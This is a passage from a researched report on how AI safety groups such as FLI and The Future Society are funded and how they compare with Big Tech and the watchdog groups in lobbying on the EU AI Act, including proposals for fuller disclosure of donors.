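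FLI both lobbied on the EU AI Act and paid another group to do so. Kindora's list of grants from FLI's tax filings includes $120,000 to The Future Society for "advocacy around the EU AI Act". Most of the money FLI gives away came from Buterin.

In its register entry, The Future Society declares that it has no affiliations and does "not represent interests of any entity other than The Future Society". An MEP who heard similar arguments from it and FLI would have had good reason to want to know that FLI was funding it. The grant doesn't make The Future Society FLI's agent, and the two groups may simply have held the same views.

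According to the entry, The Future Society also gets 10% to 12.5% of its yearly revenue from sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. The sponsors include companies and law firms. Each pays about 1% of the budget, so The Future Society didn't have to name them, and it is unclear from the entry whether any are technology companies. The sponsors' share and the five contributors' 96% add up to more than 100%, so either revenue exceeded the budget or some sponsors are also among the contributors.

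### Does the label "EA-funded" fit?

Critics often describe safety groups like these as "EA-funded", a label that fits FLI best in the years before Buterin's gift. Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the largest funder associated with effective altruism (EA). It gave FLI four general-support grants between 2017 and 2020, worth $626,000 in all. The 2020 grant, for $176,000, was equal to more than a third of what FLI raised that year.

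Open Philanthropy has given FLI $1.9 million in total, according to a page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. That is about 0.3% of the value of Buterin's gift. FLI also lists grants of its own, including $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism.

Buterin gave away his own cryptocurrency, not money from effective altruists. He shares the effective altruism movement's concern about AI, and wrote in November 2023 that AI could become "the new apex species on the planet" and might end humanity. Many people outside the movement have the same fear.

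"Musk-backed" also described FLI's finances poorly by November 2022. Musk paid for FLI's first research grant programme soon after its founding in 2014. But in 2021, everyone other than Buterin gave less than 1% of what FLI raised, so Musk's share can't have been larger than that.

It is harder to say whether Tallinn's donations count as EA money. He has funded AI safety research for over a decade and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given to FLI and to many groups close to effective altruism. Calling his donations EA money is defensible, but they too are small compared with Buterin's.

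The claim that effective altruists fund The Future Society remains unproven. The McGovern Foundation, one of its donors, got its wealth from a publisher of computer magazines and is not usually counted among effective altruism's funders. FLI's contribution probably came mostly from Buterin. The register entry doesn't show whether the remaining 70% of The Future Society's funding came from effective altruists.

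FLI relies on a cryptocurrency fortune, and had earlier help from people who made their money in technology. The filings support this description, which is more accurate than "EA-funded".

### FLI's replies

FLI says it takes no money from Big Tech, governments or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work). It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would refuse. The accounts are consistent with this claim. From 2023 to 2025, donors other than Lightcone gave FLI about $750,000 in total, so an undisclosed corporate donor could have paid for only a small part of its work.

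The policy covers companies but not people who made money from them. According to Bordelon, Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he is a donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as well as a director. FLI answers that he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. It adds that "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions." In an earlier version of the same page, FLI wrote more bluntly that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". His role is the same in both versions, but the newer wording makes it sound more routine.

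Tallinn's investments give him a financial interest in how governments regulate AI, but that interest doesn't clearly favour the positions FLI takes. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that licences for AI developers and limits on open models, both of which FLI favours, could entrench the leading companies. Anthropic's investors would then gain. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, denied that FLI was promoting rules that would benefit those companies, and said that its "modest efforts" were tiny beside Big Tech's spending against regulation. The pause that FLI called for in 2023 would have hurt Anthropic.

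On a podcast in November 2023, he said that safety research would not be ready in time, so he would focus on "regulatory interventions" and perhaps on hiring lobbyists. FLI's only comment on these remarks was that US rules cap its own lobbying at $1 million a year.

FLI says that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. He publicly distanced himself from FLI in March 2026, which supports that account, since a donor who controlled the organisation could have changed its course instead. He also had little financial leverage by then, because the money had belonged to FLI and its related organisations for almost five years.

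## Are the two sides held to the same standard, and did money decide the outcome?

FLI discloses its spending on EU lobbying, which the Transparency Register doesn't require of non-commercial registrants. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), FLI reported in a free-text note in its entry that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including staff salaries and the cost of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. This figure allows a rough comparison with Big Tech.

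### Spending and staff

Meta ranked first in the watchdogs' 2025 list, at €10 million a year, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a news report on their study. FLI's figure is about a twentieth of Meta's and 0.3% of the €151 million the watchdogs estimated for the whole digital sector.

These ratios are rough because the figures come from different years and Meta's €10 million is the minimum of a band with no upper limit. Both industry figures also cover all digital policy, while FLI works mainly on AI, so the gap in spending on the AI Act alone was probably narrower.

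FLI's figure also leaves out its grants to other groups. Adding the €365,000 it gave The Future Society in 2023 would bring the total to about €810,000, or 8% of Meta's budget. Even adding The Future Society's entire budget for that year instead, including its work outside Europe, would bring the total to €2.4 million, about a quarter of Meta's.

EU advocacy made up only about 3% of FLI's total spending in 2024. Using the total instead would reverse the result, because FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, roughly four times what Meta spent on EU lobbying.

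| | Lobbying costs | Full-time posts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2023) | €9 million to €9,999,999 | 18.45 | 41 |
| FLI (2024) | €446,619 | 3.25 | 6 |
| The Future Society (2023) | Not declared | 2 | 4 |

Meta spent at least 20 times as much as FLI but had fewer than six times as many full-time posts. Outside firms account for part of the difference. LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries* lists 14 consultancies and law firms, which together cost Meta between €1.2 million and €1.9 million. One of them, Trilligent, received between €400,000 and €499,999, about as much as FLI's EU advocacy budget. Meta's staff count also excludes employees who spend 5% or less of their time on lobbying, so it may miss senior executives who attend only a few meetings.

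### Meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts lists 222 high-level Commission meetings for Meta and seven for The Future Society, though two of the seven have the same date, subject and official, so there were probably only six. The comparison is unfair to Meta because its list goes back to 2014 and includes meetings on subjects such as data protection and child safety.

In 2023 Meta had six meetings with descriptions that mentioned AI, and four of them also covered other subjects. The Future Society had three, all on the AI Act and in the last weeks of the trilogues. It spoke to Werner Stengg, a Commission cabinet member, on 30 November, and Meta met him the next day. So a small non-profit could get a meeting at a decisive moment, but Meta also met two commissioners, Thierry Breton and Věra Jourová, while The Future Society met only cabinet members.

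Industry's advantage came mostly from the number of companies and associations asking for meetings. Big Tech averaged three lobby meetings a day in the first half of 2025, counting meetings on all subjects, according to the watchdogs' analysis summarised by MLex.

### What each form leaves out

Companies must disclose their lobby budgets, though their payments to think tanks and associations are hard to trace. Meta's Transparency Register entry lists nearly 60 memberships and sponsorships, including the think tanks CEPS and Bruegel and the small-business network SME Connect, but gives no amounts.

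Recipients sometimes publish funding details that the Transparency Register may not require. Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026) puts Google's contribution to that Brussels think tank between €101,000 and €250,000, excluding membership fees. In the Register, a non-commercial think tank with a budget above €2.5 million could omit a donor of that size.

The Future Society, a non-profit, gives exact amounts for its main donors but no lobbying costs, so nobody can tell how much of its €2 million budget it spent on influencing the EU.

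A named donor may also be passing on someone else's money. Suppose an investor puts €377,000 into an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and recommends a grant to The Future Society. The Future Society would truthfully enter the foundation's name, and the investor's name would not appear. The entry would look the same if the money had come from ten people with no interest in AI companies. Friends of Europe has a stricter policy of naming the "ultimate funder" even when money reaches it through an intermediary.

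### Who funds the watchdogs and digital rights groups?

The organisations that criticise Big Tech's lobbying also depend on donors, and they differ widely in what they publish.

| Group | Where the money comes from | What it publishes about donors |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Foundations and individuals; refuses corporate and EU money | 15 foundations and funds for 2024, with amounts |
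| LobbyControl | Mainly individuals; refuses corporate money | Foundations with amounts; individuals who give more than 5% of its budget or €100,000 |
| AlgorithmWatch | Mainly foundations and other non-profits | Total grants in its accounts, without funders' names |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | Foundations, companies, individuals and members | Foundations and main corporate donors, without amounts |

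LobbyControl depends least on any one donor. Its *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026) shows an income of €2.24 million for 2025, 84% of it from private individuals. More than 12,000 people gave less than €400 each, and together they supplied 60% of its income. Its largest institutional funder, the Schöpflin Stiftung, gave €160,000, or 7%, whereas FLI got 99% of its revenue from one donor that year.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are* goes well beyond the register's requirements and lists even a funder that gave €18,000. The largest amounts in euros are €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation and about €130,000 from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of George Soros's network. But the list also includes €54,000 from Tides, an American organisation that passes on other donors' money, and those donors are as hard to identify as the ones behind The Future Society's grant from Silicon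 Valley.

Corporate Europe Observatory has links to technology money too. It received about €93,000 from the David and Lucy Packard Foundation, whose wealth came from Hewlett-Packard. This connection is remote, as were some of the connections the group drew between European start-ups and American companies. Another funder, Reset, gave €70,167 and has the openly political aim of stopping Big Tech "from profiting off public harm". Corporate Europe Observatory prints that aim beside the amount.

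EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, takes money directly from technology companies. According to EDRi's *Funding*, companies may supply up to 30% of its yearly budget, and no single corporate donation may exceed 7.5% of EDRi's income from the previous year. Its corporate donors in 2025 included Mozilla, NordVPN, the search company DuckDuckGo and Vodafone Germany. DuckDuckGo competes with Google, and companies that sell privacy tools may gain from public concern about surveillance. These interests deserve the same attention as Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, though they don't discredit EDRi's positions.

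AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, received €1.93 million in grants in 2025, or 96% of its income. Its *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) describes the funders only as foundations and other non-profits in Germany and abroad. The group has signed a voluntary German transparency standard, according to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*.

One of its funders, the European AI & Society Fund, has published its grants. *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) lists €165,607 for AlgorithmWatch and €160,000 for EDRi, for work until the end of 2025. Both grants were partly for advocacy on how the EU carries out the AI Act, and in that respect they resemble FLI's grant to The Future Society for advocacy on the law.

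The European AI & Society Fund is itself an intermediary, though a more open one than a donor-advised fund. The King Baudouin Foundation lists the fund's backers, including the Ford Foundation, Open Society, the Mozilla Foundation and Luminate, which eBay's founder set up. Readers can see who paid into the pool but not whose money reached AlgorithmWatch. In *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), the fund warned that its grantees relied heavily on Open Society, Luminate and the Bosch foundation, which left them exposed if those funders changed their priorities.

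Technology fortunes therefore support both the safety groups and many of their critics. Some organisations take money from both sets of donors. In *Financial Transparency*, the European think tank interface lists Luminate and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its five largest funders in 2024.

### Did talk of existential risk help Big Tech?

In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the focus on existential risk helped Big Tech by giving companies access to political leaders, letting them appear virtuous by making voluntary commitments about the distant future, and drawing attention away from harm AI was already causing.

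Yet the same article twice relied on The Future Society. It quoted the group's criticism of developers who warn regulators about their models while racing to build more dangerous ones. It also cited the group's estimate that about ten companies would fall into the strictest category for foundation models. Neither passage mentions who funds The Future Society, although the article questions the independence of AI experts with Big Tech funding.

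The two positions are compatible. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission's expert group had not taken the philosopher Thomas Metzinger seriously when he proposed limits on AI that people can't understand or control. Corporate Europe Observatory seems to have objected more to how companies used concern about advanced AI than to the concern itself.

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues more broadly in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talked up future catastrophe to make discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023 and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. He adds that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. But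 he attributes that call to "some executives, including Elon Musk" and leaves out FLI, which published the letter and had been lobbying for binding rules for almost two years.

FLI's early lobbying doesn't fit the theory well. In January 2022, its two EU staff openly named existential risk as a priority in *AMA* (Brakel and Uuk, 2022). They also said FLI had backed an EDRi statement on the AI Act that addressed bias and discrimination.

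That March, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a Parliament hearing that general-purpose AI should meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, reported FLI's argument that exempting general-purpose AI would shift liability from American and Chinese developers to the European companies that use their systems. Corporate Europe Observatory made much the same argument a year later. Jones also wrote that EDRi's Sarah Chander "concurred" at the hearing, but he quoted her on a different point, the duties for organisations that use high-risk AI.

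In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed to include general-purpose AI in the law. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) presented this as France backing "a major FLI position". FLI had asked for the change since the first draft and had just held a workshop on it for parliamentary assistants. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Catelijne Muller, who heads the AI policy group ALLAI, had also argued for it, at the March hearing. FLI may have helped to persuade France, but its own newsletter isn't enough to show that. By November 2023, however, France was resisting binding rules for foundation models.

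Politico's 2022 article, as NEWS.am summarised it, described Google and Microsoft as on the losing side of FLI's arguments. It also reported worries that FLI's concern with unlikely threats could distract from more pressing problems. The two companies opposed the duties FLI wanted for developers in their lobby papers, which supports the first point.

The distraction argument is more plausible for the public debate in 2023 than for FLI's lobbying the year before. In October 2023, when foundation models dominated the talks, negotiators agreed in principle to let companies assess for themselves whether some of their systems were high-risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations had opposed this, and the Parliament's legal service had criticised it. The dispute over foundation models may have drawn attention away from these objections. But companies had long lobbied for self-assessment,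 so they might have got it anyway.

### What each side gained in the final Act

The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

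| Who wanted it | Request | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for general-purpose AI | Testing and cybersecurity duties, but only for models with systemic risk |
| Google | No special tier for advanced models | A tier for models with systemic risk |
| Microsoft | Duties only for the most capable models | Heaviest duties for these, lighter ones for others |
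| Google, Microsoft and Meta | No disclosure of copyrighted training material | A public summary of training content |
| Microsoft | No reference to independent experts | Mandatory testing, but not necessarily by outsiders |
| Technology companies | Self-assessment of whether a system is high-risk | Allowed under certain conditions |
| EDRi | Impact assessments by all users of high-risk AI | Required from public bodies and some companies |

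Safety groups won the principle that developers of the most capable models should have specific duties. Industry avoided having these models classed as high-risk by default and kept the right to do much of the checking itself. Developers of open models, such as Meta and Mistral, also got exemptions from some duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Rights groups won bans on practices such as social scoring but failed to prevent companies from assessing their own systems.

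If spending alone had determined the outcome, Google would probably have defeated the tier for advanced models. But the tier is weak evidence of FLI's influence, because lawmakers had their own reasons to act after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft also wanted the law to focus on the most capable models, so the result partly suited a company with a far larger lobby budget than FLI's.

Money may matter more in setting technical standards, which takes years and attracts little publicity. The Act leaves many details to European standards bodies. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies have whole teams for this work, and that consultants can join without naming their clients. Most NGOs can't spare the staff. The European AI & Society Fund gave €105,120 to ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, partly to counter that imbalance.

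### Proposals for change and the NGO-funding dispute

The simplest reform would be to require non-commercial registrants to declare their lobbying costs again, as they did before September 2021. FLI's voluntary figure shows that even an organisation working in several countries can produce an estimate. Small groups would have more paperwork, and research organisations would have to decide which reports count as lobbying, but companies already make similar judgements. Companies could also state what they pay each think tank and association.

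A rule on ultimate funders would be harder to write. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the register to expose hidden money. *Lobbying the EU* gives the example of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opened a Brussels office and whose right-wing libertarian funders the register doesn't reveal. A rule that exposed them would also have to cover Tides and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

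Other proposals concern access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have petitioned for an end to secret trilogues, and the European Ombudsman has asked the Parliament to consider publishing their documents. Well-connected lobbyists often see the drafts anyway, which weakens the argument negotiators may make that they need some privacy to compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory also wants lawmakers to learn from the restrictions on tobacco lobbying. That comparison is weaker, since regulators often need technical information that only AI developers have, and the tobacco rules rest on an international treaty with no equivalent for AI.

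The main objection to fuller donor disclosure is that opponents can use the information to attack an organisation's funding. Since 2024 right-wing MEPs have challenged EU grants to NGOs, especially environmental groups. In June 2025 the leaders of the Parliament's political groups decided to set up a working group to examine such funding. Corporate Europe Observatory, in a summary republished by Brave New Europe, said that pressure from these MEPs had led the Commission to act against civil society funding, even though it must have known their arguments were false.

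*Influence of NGOs on the European legislative process* (2025), a study from the Patriots for Europe Foundation, which is linked to the far right, says NGO lobbying has little or no documentation. This criticism is fair for lobbying costs, which are missing, but it ignores the donors and meetings that are already public.

The German newspaper Die Welt went further and reported "secret contracts" between environmental groups and the Commission. LobbyControl complained to the German Press Council, which reprimanded the paper in December 2025 for seriously misleading its readers. In its 2026 annual report, LobbyControl wrote that many organisations could still lose their funding because of such campaigns. LobbyControl is a party to this dispute, but the reprimand independently supports its complaint.

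The dispute concerns public money. Corporate Europe Observatory refuses EU funding, and FLI says it takes no money from any government. But the dispute also matters for private donors, because hostile politicians can use a list of funders to choose whom to attack. Open Society, which supports Corporate Europe Observatory and EDRi, has faced such attacks for years. This risk is a good reason to protect people who give modest sums, but not to hide a donor who supplies a large share of a lobby group's budget. LobbyControl's rule is a workable compromise. In 2025, eight people who each gave it more than €10,000 stayed anonymous, but anyone who gave over €100,000 would have had to agree to be named.
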